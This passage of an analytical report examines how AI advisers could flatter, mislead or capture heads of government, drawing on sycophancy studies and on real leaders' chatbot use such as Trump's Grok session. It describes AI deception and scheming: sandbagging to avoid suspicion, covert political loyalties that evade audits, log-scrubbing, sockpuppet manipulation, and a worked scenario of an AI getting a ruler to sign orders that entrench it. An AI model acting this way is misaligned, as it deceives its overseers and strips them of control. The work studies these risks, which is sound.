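Park asked the two versions of Llama to rank the interests of five groups with a stake in a company's decisions. The model put shareholders first in 69 percent of its answers before training and 28 percent afterwards. It put customers first in 8 percent before and 42 percent afterwards. A government might adapt this test by asking a model to rank the interests of the country's soldiers, its taxpayers and the other side's civilians.

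### How much systems flatter

Researchers use "sycophancy" for several behaviours and measure each differently. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) describes three common tests. In the first, the tester objects to a correct answer and counts how often the model switches to a wrong one. In the second, the user states an opinion and the tester counts how often the model agrees. The third checks whether the model protects the user's self-image, for instance by comforting them, avoiding direct advice or accepting the premise of their question.

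The third kind matters most for a ruler, because her questions often contain a premise, such as that a neighbour intends to attack. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) summarises a test of this kind in which 11 models protected the user's self-image more than people did, by 45 percentage points on average. In 48 percent of moral conflicts, the models supported whichever side the user took, so if two ministers each described their quarrel to the same system, it would often tell both that they were right.

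*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models with people on 11,587 questions and statements about things the writer had done or might do. Some came from a Reddit forum where readers vote on whether the writer behaved badly. In 2,000 cases where readers had blamed the writer, the models sided with the writer 51 percent of the time. They also endorsed 47 percent of a set of harmful plans, including lying about having sent documents and copying a former supervisor's signature.

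Cheng and colleagues report that models affirm users' actions 49 percent more often than people do. This figure appears to be an average of gaps in percentage points, so the difference is larger than it sounds. On ordinary requests for advice, people endorsed the writer's action 39 percent of the time, and adding the reported gap of 48 points would put the models at about 87 percent. The people compared were advice columnists and people who wrote popular Reddit answers, who may be blunter than a friend or colleague.

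In one of the study's experiments, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their lives with either a sycophantic AI or one willing to disagree. After eight rounds, those with the sycophantic AI rated themselves about 25 percent more in the right and were about 10 percent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also thought its answers were better, trusted it more and were keener to use it again. In a related experiment with imagined quarrels, it made no difference whether people believed the reply came from an AI or a person. People who saw their adviser as objective were affected more.

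Rulers also quarrel with allies and enemies, and have to decide whether to apologise, back down or hold out. In the 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues, the sycophantic AI was less likely to mention the other person or their point of view. In a dispute with a neighbouring state, much of an adviser's job is to explain how the other side sees it.

Schwardmann found that the information in a sycophantic model's advice usually outweighed its flattery, which seems to conflict with these results. The type of decision may explain the difference. A quarrel involves few checkable facts, and the AI hears only one side of it, so its advice contains little information to outweigh the flattery. If so, a ruler has less reason to worry about flattery when she asks about steel production than when she asks whether a rival has insulted her.

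Laboratory questions can also make flattery look more common than it is in daily use. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) analysed about 38,000 real conversations in which people asked its Claude models what to do in their own lives. An automatic check by another Claude model found sycophancy in 9 percent of them, but in 25 percent of those about relationships. The rate was 18 percent when the user pushed back and 9 percent when the user didn't. Anthropic was testing its own product, and none of its nine categories covered politics or government.

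Anthropic reports that a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, was sycophantic about half as often as the previous version on relationship questions, though it can't say how much of the improvement came from training aimed at the problem. Updates can also make flattery worse. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o after widespread complaints that it agreed with users too much. If an update made a ruler's AI adviser more flattering, she might think it had improved, since people like sycophantic answers. The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"* reports a similar result from an Anthropic analysis of 1.5 million conversations. In rare cases the AI weakened users' ability to make their own decisions, and those users at first rated the conversations well.

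### Would a ruler get more flattery than other users?

Most of these tests use one question or a short conversation, but a government system may take many steps to produce a briefing, checking and revising as it goes. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models both ways. In the multi-step setting, sycophancy was 12.8 percentage points higher on average and accuracy was 6.3 points lower. Each time a model reconsidered its answer, it had another chance to give in. More capable models sometimes gave in more.

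A system's memory of its user can also slant its advice. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) tests what happens when a system stores a user's belief or preference and retrieves it during a later task. Suppose a president remarks in March that a neighbouring leader is bluffing. In June she asks for a neutral assessment of that leader's troop movements, without repeating the remark. Even if she and her staff have forgotten it, the system may shape its answer to fit her earlier view.

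Researchers disagree about whether rank makes flattery worse. In one set of experiments, a user's claim to be an expert changed sycophancy rates by no more than 4.4 percentage points, and the researchers concluded that stating an opinion was enough to trigger agreement. *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (2026) argues that a model may discount such claims because any user can make them. It instead tested opinions attributed to a third person with a recognised position, such as a board-certified physician, and argues that deference then rises with rank. An aide who types that the president thinks an attack is coming is also attributing an opinion to someone of high rank. If the second view is right, a model could give a more deferential answer to a question from a president's office than to the same question from a university, and audits by outsiders would miss the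 difference.

### Models set up to mislead

Deception is harder to interpret than flattery because testers usually induce it, and the results depend on how much they did to induce it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), which covers nine studies with 10,101 people, separates two cases. In one, researchers gave models a hidden goal and told them to use particular manipulative techniques. In the other, they gave models only the goal, to see whether the models would manipulate people without being told to. The second case is closer to what a ruler might face from a vendor with an interest in a decision, because the vendor would only need to state the goal and could truthfully deny asking for manipulation.

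*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) adapted a party game in which one player secretly leads the enemy faction. The model played that role, and the other players demanded to know which side it was on. Telling the truth would probably lose the game. All 38 models lied at least once, though some had as few as two attempts. People also lie when they play this game, and that is not taken as evidence that they would deceive a president. The experiment shows that current models can lie for advantage and that their training does not rule it out.

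Developers can also train a model to deceive. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained three small open models to serve one politician's interests. If a user held extreme views and acting on them would help that politician, the model encouraged the user to act. Otherwise it behaved like an ordinary assistant. The loyalty appeared in about 70 percent of the conversations meant to trigger it, and in at most 1 percent of those about a different politician. The training worked about equally well in all three models, the largest of which was about 20 times the size of the smallest.

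Auditors who could only question the finished models rarely found the loyalty, and did little better when they knew whom it served. Checking the training data worked much better. A government that rents a system from a vendor would usually be limited to questioning the finished model, because it won't have access to the training data.

This loyalty is narrower than the kind that could capture a ruler. The models advised people with extreme views to do extreme things, whereas a president's AI adviser would have to slant its answers on budgets, appointments and border incidents that its makers could not list in advance. Lamerton and Roger place their models between a simple backdoor, where a fixed phrase triggers a fixed response, and a general loyalty that would work in any situation. A general loyalty would be harder to build and would influence many more answers, which should give auditors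 more chances to notice it. Nobody has yet shown how the wider influence and the greater chance of detection balance out.

### Misleading that nobody asked for

In reinforcement learning, scores from an automatic grader shape the model. A model that does what its users want will behave the same as one that does whatever the grader rewards, as long as the users and the grader agree. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), from OpenAI and the safety laboratory Apollo Research, presents a way to tell the two models apart.

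Researchers made two copies of the same model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. The other learned the reverse. Both then faced a coding task in which they had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and finishing the job.

The team ran this experiment on versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in its training. In the late version, the copy that believed the grader rewarded finishing the task broke its promise 87 percent of the time, and the copy that believed the grader rewarded honesty broke it 9 percent of the time. In an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. The late version already broke its promise about 87 percent of the time before it saw any of the documents.

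The method resembles the test for whether an adviser has captured a ruler. The researchers changed what the model believed about its grader, held everything else as constant as they could, and found that its behaviour changed. By the end of training, whether this model kept its word depended largely on what it thought the grader wanted.

The result is weaker evidence about products, because these versions of o3 had no safety training and were never released. Most of the tests involved programming, where graders are easy to reason about, and Højmark and colleagues say that their conclusions hold only for the kinds of task they tested. A model could seek its grader's approval when writing code but its user's approval when chatting.

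If the tendency does carry over to advice, its effect on a ruler will depend on who grades the system. Suppose an intelligence agency keeps training its system on the scores that senior analysts give its reports. A reward-seeking system would write reports that those analysts like. If they favoured a strike, the president would get reports that favoured one too, and the analysts might never realise that their scores had caused this.

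Commercial models have shown related behaviour without any planted beliefs. Højmark and colleagues cite a case that Anthropic published about its Claude Mythos model. The model obtained the correct answers to a task without permission, then handed in a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Nobody had told it to hide what it had done from its overseers. Only a test score was at stake, but a ruler relies on the same overseers to notice when her adviser has gone wrong.

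Kumarage, Bauer and colleagues at Amazon looked for such behaviour more broadly in *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026). They wrote over 1,000 scenarios that tempted models to deceive, cheat or evade controls, without telling them to. Across 11 models whose weights anyone can download, they detected risky behaviour in 14 percent of cases for the best model and 73 percent for the worst. Newer models did much better than older ones from the same families.

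That improvement could mean that developers have made their models more honest, but Kumarage and colleagues suspect that the models have become better at recognising tests. When Højmark and colleagues told a model that its grader and its users wanted different things, it sometimes wrote that this looked like a test and sided with the users. Partly to avoid this, they used training to give the model those beliefs instead. Few governments could do the same with a system they rent, so a good score on their own tests might show only that the system recognised the test.

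### What nobody has measured

No test has yet measured a deployed system steering a real leader over months towards an aim of its own. Velez's experiment lasted eight weeks, but the researchers chose the aim and the users were ordinary people. The o3 experiments found a tendency that nobody had intended, but they used programming tasks and involved no leader. Lamerton and Roger's models served a politician because the researchers had made them do so.

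Even taken together, these findings can't be used to estimate how often an AI system would mislead a head of government. A system could have an unintended aim that has no bearing on policy, which is probably true of a preference for passing programming tests. Or its aim could bear on policy but make little difference, because the ruler already agrees with it or has colleagues who object. Evidence that a system tends to break promises in code doesn't show whether it has aims that bear on policy or whether those aims would change a ruler's decisions, so each of those questions needs its own evidence.

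A direct study would compare what a leader's AI system told her with what she then decided, and would put the same questions to a version of the system with a different aim. Governments have the records needed for the comparison, and vendors have the means to test the other version, but neither has much reason to publish the results.

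## Observed use: leaders who consult AI

The public learns how a leader uses AI when an official tells a reporter or the leader chooses to describe it. The best-documented case, which came out through an official, involves an American president, a chatbot, its owner and a military raid. The central part of that case rests on one person's account of a meeting.

### What Trump asked Grok

In December 2025 Elon Musk went to the Oval Office for what Time magazine calls a "clandestine" meeting, where President Trump spent hours questioning Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, about his presidency and legacy. American forces were then firing missiles at Venezuelan boats that Trump accused of smuggling drugs, and he asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. According to an official who was present, Grok's answer described Maduro as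 a repressive and deeply unpopular dictator whose fall many Venezuelans would probably celebrate. US forces seized Maduro on 3 January 2026. Celebrations followed, and officials told Time that Trump came away thinking Grok was "ingenious". Time published the story on 1 October 2026, and *How Trump Uses AI Chatbots* (Goddard, 2026) reproduces the passage.

Time did not name the official. Bot Mutiny's *Trump Quizzed Grok on Maduro Capture Reaction, TIME Reports* (2026) points out that the article also carried no response from the White House, Musk or xAI about the exchange. Later coverage contains no denial either. *Trump Hit With Demand Over His Secret Chatbot Sessions* (Kimmins, 2026) reports that after two senior House Democrats demanded the White House's chatbot records, an official replied only that the White House keeps every record the law requires, which neither confirms nor denies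 the meeting. The lawmakers also treat the story as unconfirmed. The letter from House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2026) asks Trump whether he has "actually been soliciting advice" from Grok. In September, before the story appeared, Trump told reporters, "I use AI. Yes, I do," and then refused to say how, according to Han's *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling* (2026).

Some retellings go further than Time's original account. The headline of Tomazin (2026), *Jaw-Dropping Way Trump, 80, Got Talked Into a War Is Leaked*, presents Grok as having persuaded Trump, but the article itself matches Time's account, in which Trump asked for a prediction and got one. In neither account did Grok recommend the raid or Trump ask whether to order it.

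The public record doesn't show how Trump worded the question, whether Musk suggested it, which version of Grok answered, what instructions it was running under, or what Musk said while the answer was on the screen. The celebrations are also uncertain. The lawmakers say the people celebrating were Venezuelan exiles in the United States, and a president can learn little from their mood about how people in Caracas will react to the removal of their government.

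### Did the answer lead to the raid?

There is no evidence that it did. *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (AFP in The Korea Times, 2026) and *Did Trump Ask AI for Advice on Maduro?* (Tech Times UK, 2026) both note this when describing the lawmakers' demands.

The timing suggests that Trump was already heading in that direction. In August 2025, four months before the meeting, his administration doubled the reward for information leading to Maduro's arrest to $50 million. On the morning of the raid he told Fox News that the troops had "rehearsed and practiced like nobody's ever seen", according to the transcript in Senate Democrats' *President Trump Calls in for a Live Interview on Fox and Friends* (2026). He didn't say when the rehearsals began. But the meeting took place at most 33 days before the raid, and a raid on a defended capital takes a long time to prepare, so some of the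 preparation probably happened before the meeting.

A president can prepare a raid and still hesitate to launch it, so early planning doesn't rule out that the AI's answer persuaded him to go ahead. If he was hesitating because he feared Venezuelans would rally round Maduro, a confident prediction of street parties could have removed his last doubt. If he had already decided, it made no difference. The reports don't indicate how sure he was in December.

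Hindsight probably also affected which question became famous. Someone who questions a chatbot for several hours asks dozens of things, and the story came out nine months later, when the raid was already well known. If Trump had asked that day about capturing some other leader and then done nothing, the official would have had little reason to mention it. An investigator trying to judge Grok's influence would need the full list of questions and what Trump did after each one.

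### What capture would have needed

Epistemic capture requires an adviser with other aims, and Musk, who was in the room, had aims of his own. He controls the company that decides how Grok answers. He had quarrelled publicly with Maduro in 2024, when Maduro ordered a ten-day block on Musk's social network, X. He was also selling Grok, and Kimmins notes that the Pentagon had signed a multi-million-dollar deal for it in July 2025. That same month, users noticed that the newest Grok sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering questions on contested subjects. xAI explained that the model had been searching for its maker's opinion, and changed the model's instructions.

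This means Trump could not have told from the screen whether anyone had adjusted Grok for the meeting, though it is not evidence that anyone did. An owner who is present can also influence the advice without touching the software, by suggesting a question, reading out the part of the answer they like best, or asking again if they dislike the first answer. If Musk himself had said that Venezuelans would celebrate, Trump would have heard one businessman's opinion, but the same claim from an AI can seem like a neutral finding.

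Capture would also have required Trump to have no other source, but as far as anyone knows, he had many. The United States has eighteen intelligence organisations, and nothing in the reports suggests that Grok replaced their assessments or that he lacked them, though he may not have read them. The lawmakers complain that he consulted Grok but not Congress. This is mainly a complaint about consent, since Congress has the power to declare war, but its members might also have asked him difficult questions.

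The most obvious question left out was who would govern Venezuela afterwards. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Time article, Trump cited the rise of Delcy Rodríguez, who had been Maduro's vice-president, as proof that American force gets results. PBS NewsHour's *Trump says Venezuela is 'not ready yet' for elections* (2026) reports that when he was asked in July 2026 when the country would vote, he answered, "They're not really ready for them yet." Tomazin calls the outcome considerably messier than the chatbot's prediction suggested. That is a little unfair to Grok, because the reported question was only about how people would react. A narrow question can leave a ruler badly prepared even when the answer is right, and an independent adviser would have helped mainly by broadening the question.

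The prediction that seemed to come true was an easy one. Tally sheets that the Venezuelan opposition collected after the 2024 election gave its candidate about two thirds of the vote, and nearly eight million Venezuelans had left the country. If one in a hundred of those emigrants went out to celebrate, that would be almost 80,000 people, which most observers would call "many".

A correct answer to an easy question should hardly raise anyone's trust in a chatbot, and it doesn't justify a president's calling one "ingenious." Suppose a president thinks a chatbot is equally likely to be a good judge of foreign opinion or to predict whatever the questioner hopes for. Either kind of chatbot would have predicted celebrations, so the celebrations should leave his confidence that it is a good judge at 50 percent. He would learn more from questions on which the two kinds differ. If a good judge answers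 such questions correctly nine times in ten and the other kind five times in ten, one correct answer should raise his confidence to 64 percent, and three in a row to 85 percent.

The best reason to think that Grok did not capture Trump on this occasion is also that the question was easy. A rival company's chatbot, or an analyst with no stake in the matter, would very probably have given the same answer, so the answer need not reflect anyone's private aims. The risk comes with later questions, when the right answer is harder to know and trust has already grown, and an adviser with hidden aims would want to start with easy ones. Tomazin writes that the quick success of the raid in Venezuela encouraged Trump to go to war with Iran, expecting another swift result, but she does not attribute this to advice from Grok.

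The owners of AI companies also influence presidents directly, and this influence is much better documented than any they have through their products. In TIME's (2026) interview transcript, Trump describes a dinner of more than two hours with "Dario", evidently Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Trump came away liking Amodei and thinking that his views on AI safety differed from how the media portrayed them. According to Bot Mutiny, Trump also told Time that his planned "AI Force" would consist of industry leaders advising him on government policy.

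On AI, Trump does not seem to lack independent information. His aides showed him his own pollster's surveys, in which many Americans feared losing their jobs to AI or losing control of it, and one aide said that he "really just didn't seem to care". If the aide is right, Trump had the information and kept his view, which looks more like agreement with the AI industry than capture by it.

### The answer President Lee published

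President Lee Jae Myung of South Korea has been much more open. In October 2026 he published an answer from Gemini, Google's chatbot, to support his side in a dispute over whether the heads of investigative agencies should attend Cabinet meetings. Their regular attendance raises doubts about the agencies' independence, since they may have to investigate members of the government. Opposition politicians objected to a president relying on a chatbot to answer a legal and constitutional question. Han reports that Lee's office replied that he had used Gemini to verify legal facts, not to make a government decision.

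The office's distinction is less reassuring than it seems, because an adviser who supplies the facts can settle a decision without making a recommendation. If Gemini had told Lee that the law barred the agency chiefs from the Cabinet room, and he had believed it, he would have had nothing left to decide. His knowledge of the subject protected him. He had practised law for years before entering politics and had already taken a position, so he was well placed to judge the answer.

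Na Kyung-won, a lawmaker from the main opposition People Power Party, asked Gemini about the issue herself. She received a warning that using the president's supervisory authority to justify the chiefs' attendance could threaten their political neutrality. She accused Lee of framing his question to get a favourable reply.

She may be right, but a single answer to each person can't prove it. Han cites the researchers Danaé Metaxa and Alex Engler, who wrote for the Carnegie Endowment that chatbots can give different answers to the same question. Suppose 70 percent of Gemini's answers to a neutral question support Lee. Two people who each ask that question once will then get opposite answers 42 percent of the time. To show that Lee's wording made the difference, someone would have to ask both versions many times and compare the totals. The two answers also might not conflict, because an arrangement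 can be lawful and still put an agency's neutrality at risk.

Na could challenge Lee's answer because it was published, whereas nobody can repeat Trump's question to Grok without knowing how he worded it. In *Can a president consult an AI oracle?*, the computer scientist Bryson (2026) answered a Korean news agency's questions about leaders who consult chatbots. She thinks people should always say where their knowledge comes from so that others can check it. Chatbots make this harder, she explains, because the sources they list may not be the material that produced the answer. Readers can still look up the sources and see whether they support the claim, if they have time.

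The news agency also asked her how anyone could tell whether a president was still in control or was just endorsing a machine's conclusion. Bryson answered that there is no simple way to monitor whether AI is being used well, and that powerful people need a network that holds them to account. She also warned about espionage. A president who types a sensitive question into a foreign company's chatbot may be telling that company what he is worried about and what he hasn't yet decided, which is valuable to anyone who wants to influence him.

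### Leaders' own assumptions

Neither president is known to have asked his chatbot to argue against him. Yarhi-Milo, a political scientist at Columbia University, wrote in Time in November 2026 of "a real risk that AI will amplify leaders' own biases". Her earlier research found that leaders tend to judge an enemy's intentions from personal impressions, such as how a meeting went, while their intelligence services pay more attention to the enemy's weapons. Chatbots could make those impressions harder to change.

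Suppose a president meets a rival at a summit, likes him, and later asks a chatbot why the rival is holding back from war. The president is assuming that the rival is holding back. If the chatbot accepts that assumption, it will list reasons such as the rival's weak economy, ageing generals and fear of sanctions. Each of these may be true, but the chatbot has made the president's hunch look like analysis, and he may later remember the reasons and forget that the hunch came first.

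Courtiers have always flattered rulers, but a ruler can usually guess that a courtier wants something. A chatbot has no visible motive, which is why Yarhi-Milo worries that it seems objective. Its flattery, like other flattery, can harm a ruler without serving any adviser's aims.

In her article she warns of a problem but doesn't measure it, and the experimental evidence is mixed. Models tend to accept the premise of a question, but in Schwardmann's experiment the information in the advice usually outweighed the flattery. Trump's exchange partly fits her description, because he was already attacking boats and wanted Maduro gone, and the answer suited him. But the answer was also probably correct, and a single agreeable answer can't show whether a system is following the evidence or the questioner's views.

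Trump could have tested Grok's prediction by also asking how the capture of Maduro might go wrong and whether Venezuelans might resent it. If Grok had predicted resentment as confidently as it had predicted celebrations, he would have known that each answer reflected the question he asked. If it had still predicted celebrations, he would have had better reason to believe it.

### Other leaders and their offices

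In August 2025, Ulf Kristersson, then Sweden's prime minister, told the newspaper Dagens industri that he often used ChatGPT and the French chatbot Le Chat for a second opinion, asking what others had done and whether his government should think the complete opposite. Critics replied that Swedes had not voted for ChatGPT. His spokesman said that Kristersson put no security-sensitive information into the systems and used them for rough guidance.

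By his own account, Kristersson used products from two companies in two countries and asked for objections. Bryson says she also tries several independent models, preferably from different countries, when an answer isn't easy to find. But a chatbot asked for the opposite view will supply one even when the case for it is weak, so its answer is more useful for finding neglected options than for deciding between them.

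Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, went beyond taking advice from AI in September 2025, when he named a system called Diella minister for public procurement. He presented it as a way to keep corruption out of government contracts. The president's decree made Rama responsible for the system, so formal authority stayed with a person. Who actually controlled tenders would depend on how often Rama or anyone else overruled Diella.

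The House Judiciary Committee Democrats describe an incident in which AI was used in intelligence work below the level of leaders. Earlier in 2026, the US military received an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Forces were preparing to intercept the ship when officials discovered that the report's author had relied on a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. The lawmakers, who draw on press reports, cite the incident to argue that chatbots are too error-prone for such decisions. Officials did catch the error before anyone boarded the ship, though only just.

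That mistake seems to have been unintentional, so it was bad advice rather than an attempt at capture. But as far as the commanders who received the report knew, they were reading an analyst's work, not consulting a chatbot. When a system writes a whole report without human involvement, as the CIA's now has, readers have no human author to question.

Chinese government offices have adopted language models on a large scale since early 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model that anyone could download and run. That February, the Futian district of Shenzhen announced 70 "digital employees" built on DeepSeek, whose tasks included checking official documents and sending residents' requests to the right department. In October 2025, China's internet regulator and its planning agency issued guidelines on the use of large models in government. The guidelines list decision support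 among the suggested uses but limit the models to an assisting role.

The propaganda officials in Pan and Chen's study sorted residents' complaints, and many of those complaints never reached the province. When a model sends requests to departments instead, local officials still choose its categories and instructions, so a complaint about the local police chief can go astray as easily as when officials sort by hand.

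### Reliance and control

Reports like these are good evidence that leaders rely on AI but poor evidence about whether they are still in control, because reliance on a biased adviser looks the same from outside as reliance on an unbiased one. Two presidents might each approve nearly everything their AI system recommends, though one system has no aims that differ from the president's and the other favours arms purchases because its maker also sells drones. A reporter who spent a month in each office would write much the same article about both.

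Leaders who talk about their chatbots may not be the most exposed, either, because they know that a machine is answering their questions. A president who has never used a chatbot may read only summaries that officials produced with one, from reports that software selected, and believe that all of it came from experts. News stories about leaders' personal habits would not reveal this.

Leaders' disclosures are also a skewed sample. They tend to mention uses that sound harmless, such as a second opinion or a check on a point of law, and Trump preferred not to mention any. Officials leak the dramatic uses, but routine drafting and sorting seldom interests anyone enough to leak it, even though that is how an adviser would most easily gain control over many decisions.

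In the Venezuelan case, four pieces of evidence would largely settle whether Grok influenced Trump's decision to use force: the transcript of the session, Grok's instructions that day, the date Trump decided to go ahead, and what his intelligence services had told him about Venezuelan opinion. If he had decided in November, the session probably mattered little. If he decided the day after the session, and nobody else had briefed him on how Venezuelans would react, there would be a strong case that Grok's forecast helped persuade him. This would be influence rather than capture, unless someone else's aims had shaped the forecast.

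## Scenarios and expert judgement: is manipulating a leader easier than seizing power directly?

Some writers argue that a misaligned AI could take power more easily by manipulating a ruler than by a direct takeover. They draw on history, reasoning about what each route would require, and fictional scenarios about the next few years.

### The emperor on Capri

The Roman emperor Tiberius left Rome in AD 26 and soon settled on the island of Capri. Sejanus, who commanded his bodyguard, controlled the emperor's communications with the outside world. If Tiberius had tried to dismiss him, Sejanus could have kept him on the island and told the Senate that the emperor was too ill to travel. Harari (2024) uses this story in *Nexus* to argue that power lies where the channels of information meet, and that Sejanus had become the real ruler. He concludes that the easiest way for an AI to seize power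 is by "ingratiating itself with some paranoid Tiberius".

In an interview with Spotmedia, *AI is not all good news for dictators*, Harari repeats that an AI would have to manipulate only one person to take over a dictatorship, whereas an American president under its influence would still face Congress, the courts and the press. He told Gardels in *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within* that learning to manipulate a paranoid autocrat would be "like stealing candy from a baby", since concubines, eunuchs and counsellors have always managed it. In a speech, he said the only thing still missing is enough trust in the algorithm among the people at the top.

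The story of Tiberius supports only part of this. Sejanus had several thousand soldiers as well as control of the emperor's letters, and an AI that only gives advice has no soldiers. Sejanus also lost his hold on the emperor. In 31 Tiberius secretly won over Macro, the commander of Rome's night watch, and had Sejanus executed. The ancient historian Josephus credits the emperor's sister-in-law Antonia, who warned Tiberius through a slave she trusted, a channel Sejanus didn't control.

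Harari also told Gardels that powerful subordinates had assassinated, overthrown or manipulated dozens of Roman emperors. This doesn't show that manipulation was easier than seizing power directly, because a general who kills his emperor has seized power directly. To compare the two routes, a historian would have to count them separately, and in the third century, when soldiers killed one emperor after another, killings would far outnumber known manipulations. That count could miss some manipulators, though, because those whose emperors never caught on may have left no trace.

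Paranoid rulers are not obviously easier to manipulate. They are easy to turn against other people, and Sejanus turned Tiberius against his own relatives by having them accused of treason. But a ruler who suspects everybody has no reason to make an exception for an AI system, and in Egorov and Sonin's model a frightened ruler picks a less competent adviser. An AI system might win such a ruler's trust by finding traitors, but it would then have to avoid coming under suspicion itself.

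### Influencing the people at the top

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) that a rogue AI would depend on people for physical work, including supplying its electricity and chips, until robots are as dexterous and as common as humans. In a government or company with a strict hierarchy, it would only need to influence the leaders, because they can influence everyone below them. The AI could persuade a dictator to help it, offer technology or political advantages in return for help, or use money and blackmail material obtained by hacking.

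Of these, only persuasion fits the definition of epistemic capture. A dictator who gives an AI control of new data centres in exchange for better missiles knows what he is trading, though he may badly misjudge the consequences.

In a scenario from Bengio and colleagues, a superintelligent AI first plans and gathers resources, then gains influence through manipulation, bribery and hacking, and finally disempowers humanity, for example with engineered bioweapons. Manipulating leaders would be part of the second stage, and the plan may still end in force. Bengio and colleagues don't claim that manipulating a leader is easier than seizing power directly. They also warn that nobody can predict the AI's exact moves, just as a chess player can't predict how a much stronger program will win.

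### The case for going through a leader

Suppose an AI system advises a head of government on security and budgets and, because of an accident in training, aims to stay in use and extend its access. To gain firm control of the state, it needs her to sign ten orders. One moves every ministry onto the same system. Another ends an outside audit on the grounds that the auditors might leak secrets. A third replaces the security chief, who distrusts the system, and a fourth pays for more data centres.

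Officials would carry out these orders because they already obey the head of government. A system acting alone would have to break into dozens of separate networks to get the same access, then keep out the people trying to recover them. It would eventually also need weapons, or control over the people who have them, while the ruler already commands an army.

The orders are also legal, and a security service that investigates break-ins has no procedure for investigating a decree the ruler signed after reading a well-argued memo. The ruler may also be partly persuaded already. Bengio and colleagues list what a power-seeking AI would seek from politics, including more data centres, less regulation of AI and more concentrated power, and many rulers want those things for their own reasons.

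The two routes differ most in the consequences of failure. A failed hack leaves evidence and alerts the defenders. If the ruler rejects the memo about the auditors, the system seems only to have given her one piece of poor advice, and it can raise the matter again next month. Persuasion still risks revealing part of the plan, as Bengio and colleagues admit. They suggest that an AI could reduce this risk by first building trust, and then only nudging a person who is already choosing between two actions.

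A hypothetical example shows how much repeated attempts can help. Suppose that each month the system has a 10 percent chance of getting a particular order signed and a 1 percent chance that somebody recognises what it is doing. In the other months nothing happens and it tries again. It would get the order signed before anyone notices about 91 percent of the time. A hacker with a single attempt would need a 91 percent chance of success to do as well.

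But taking power requires more than one order. If the system has to get all ten signed, one after another, its chance of finishing unnoticed is 0.91 to the tenth power, or 39 percent. If the monthly chance of discovery is 3 percent instead of 1, that falls to 7 percent. If discovery stays at 1 percent but each attempt has only a 1 percent chance of working, it falls to one in a thousand.

People don't always mistake a failed attempt at manipulation for poor advice. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) describes an incident from a hacking test that the UK AI Security Institute ran in July 2026. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It submitted the code from a false account, endorsed it from a second one, and emailed the project's maintainer to press for approval. Nobody had told it to do this. People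 spotted the attempt, and the institute published a report.

An AI adviser in the ruler's own office wouldn't need a false identity, so its failed attempts at manipulation would be less conspicuous. They might still weaken its influence, because a specious argument can make the person who hears it more careful and less trusting of the AI, as Levy and colleagues note.

### Where the plan could fail

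In experiments so far, eight weeks of covert argument hardly changed people's views, but slanted advice had much more effect on people who had asked for help with a decision. People who think the danger is real can argue that later systems will be more persuasive. Bengio and colleagues compare superhuman persuasion to an intelligent adult talking a child into something. They also cite the board game Go, where AI systems found strategies that the best human players had not imagined.

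The comparison with Go overstates how easily an AI could learn to manipulate a leader. A Go program can learn from millions of games, each with a clear winner, but an AI can't practise on millions of presidents. It could practise on millions of ordinary users, though a method that persuades the average user may not persuade a particular president to sign a particular order. A stronger argument that manipulation could be easy is that an AI adviser that drafts the orders and picks the reports seldom has to change anyone's mind.

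Leaders also lose office. At the rates in the example, each order takes about nine months on average, so ten in a row would take about seven and a half years, longer than most elected heads of government last. The software can stay in place after the ruler leaves, much as the late Tang eunuchs outlasted their emperors and chose the next ones. But a change of leader would still make manipulation harder, because a successor from another party would want to know why the predecessor ended the audit and might change the supplier.

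The ruler's rivals, such as opposition leaders, generals and foreign governments, will have AI advisers too, and could use them to look for signs that the ruler's system is slanted. How much this helps depends on whether people can tell which system to believe when the two accuse each other. *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* describes such a case. It was written by people working with the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts of AI progress. In the scenario, the US government orders two rival American systems to test each other. One of them, Agent-4, is misaligned. It has removed the worst evidence from its own logs, and it draws attention to the other system's most suspicious behaviour, so the human scientists can't reach a clear verdict. Meanwhile the leading Chinese system steers the experts who interpret the published results for China's leadership,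 and most of them come to doubt the case against Agent-4.

Yet in this scenario the president still shuts Agent-4 down, because it is more likely than not to be misaligned. The company's own researchers had raised the alarm, and a whistleblower had leaked their memo. A rival AI system gave the president further reason to act, though not proof. The reply that AI systems would confuse everyone is therefore only partly convincing. It is stronger where rivals' systems don't contradict each other, either because the rivals all bought the same one or because, as Bengio and colleagues fear, different systems collude when it benefits them.

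A government would also run many thousands of copies of its AI system, most of which would see only a few documents each. To capture a ruler, the copies would have to push in compatible directions for months or years without setting off a monitor. Copies with the same training may well share a bias without coordinating, which answers part of this objection. But a shared bias produces a run of slanted decisions, and taking power requires a plan. The ten orders have to come in a sensible sequence, and some copy has to keep track of the need to remove the security chief before the audit ends. The aim also has to survive when the vendor replaces the model.

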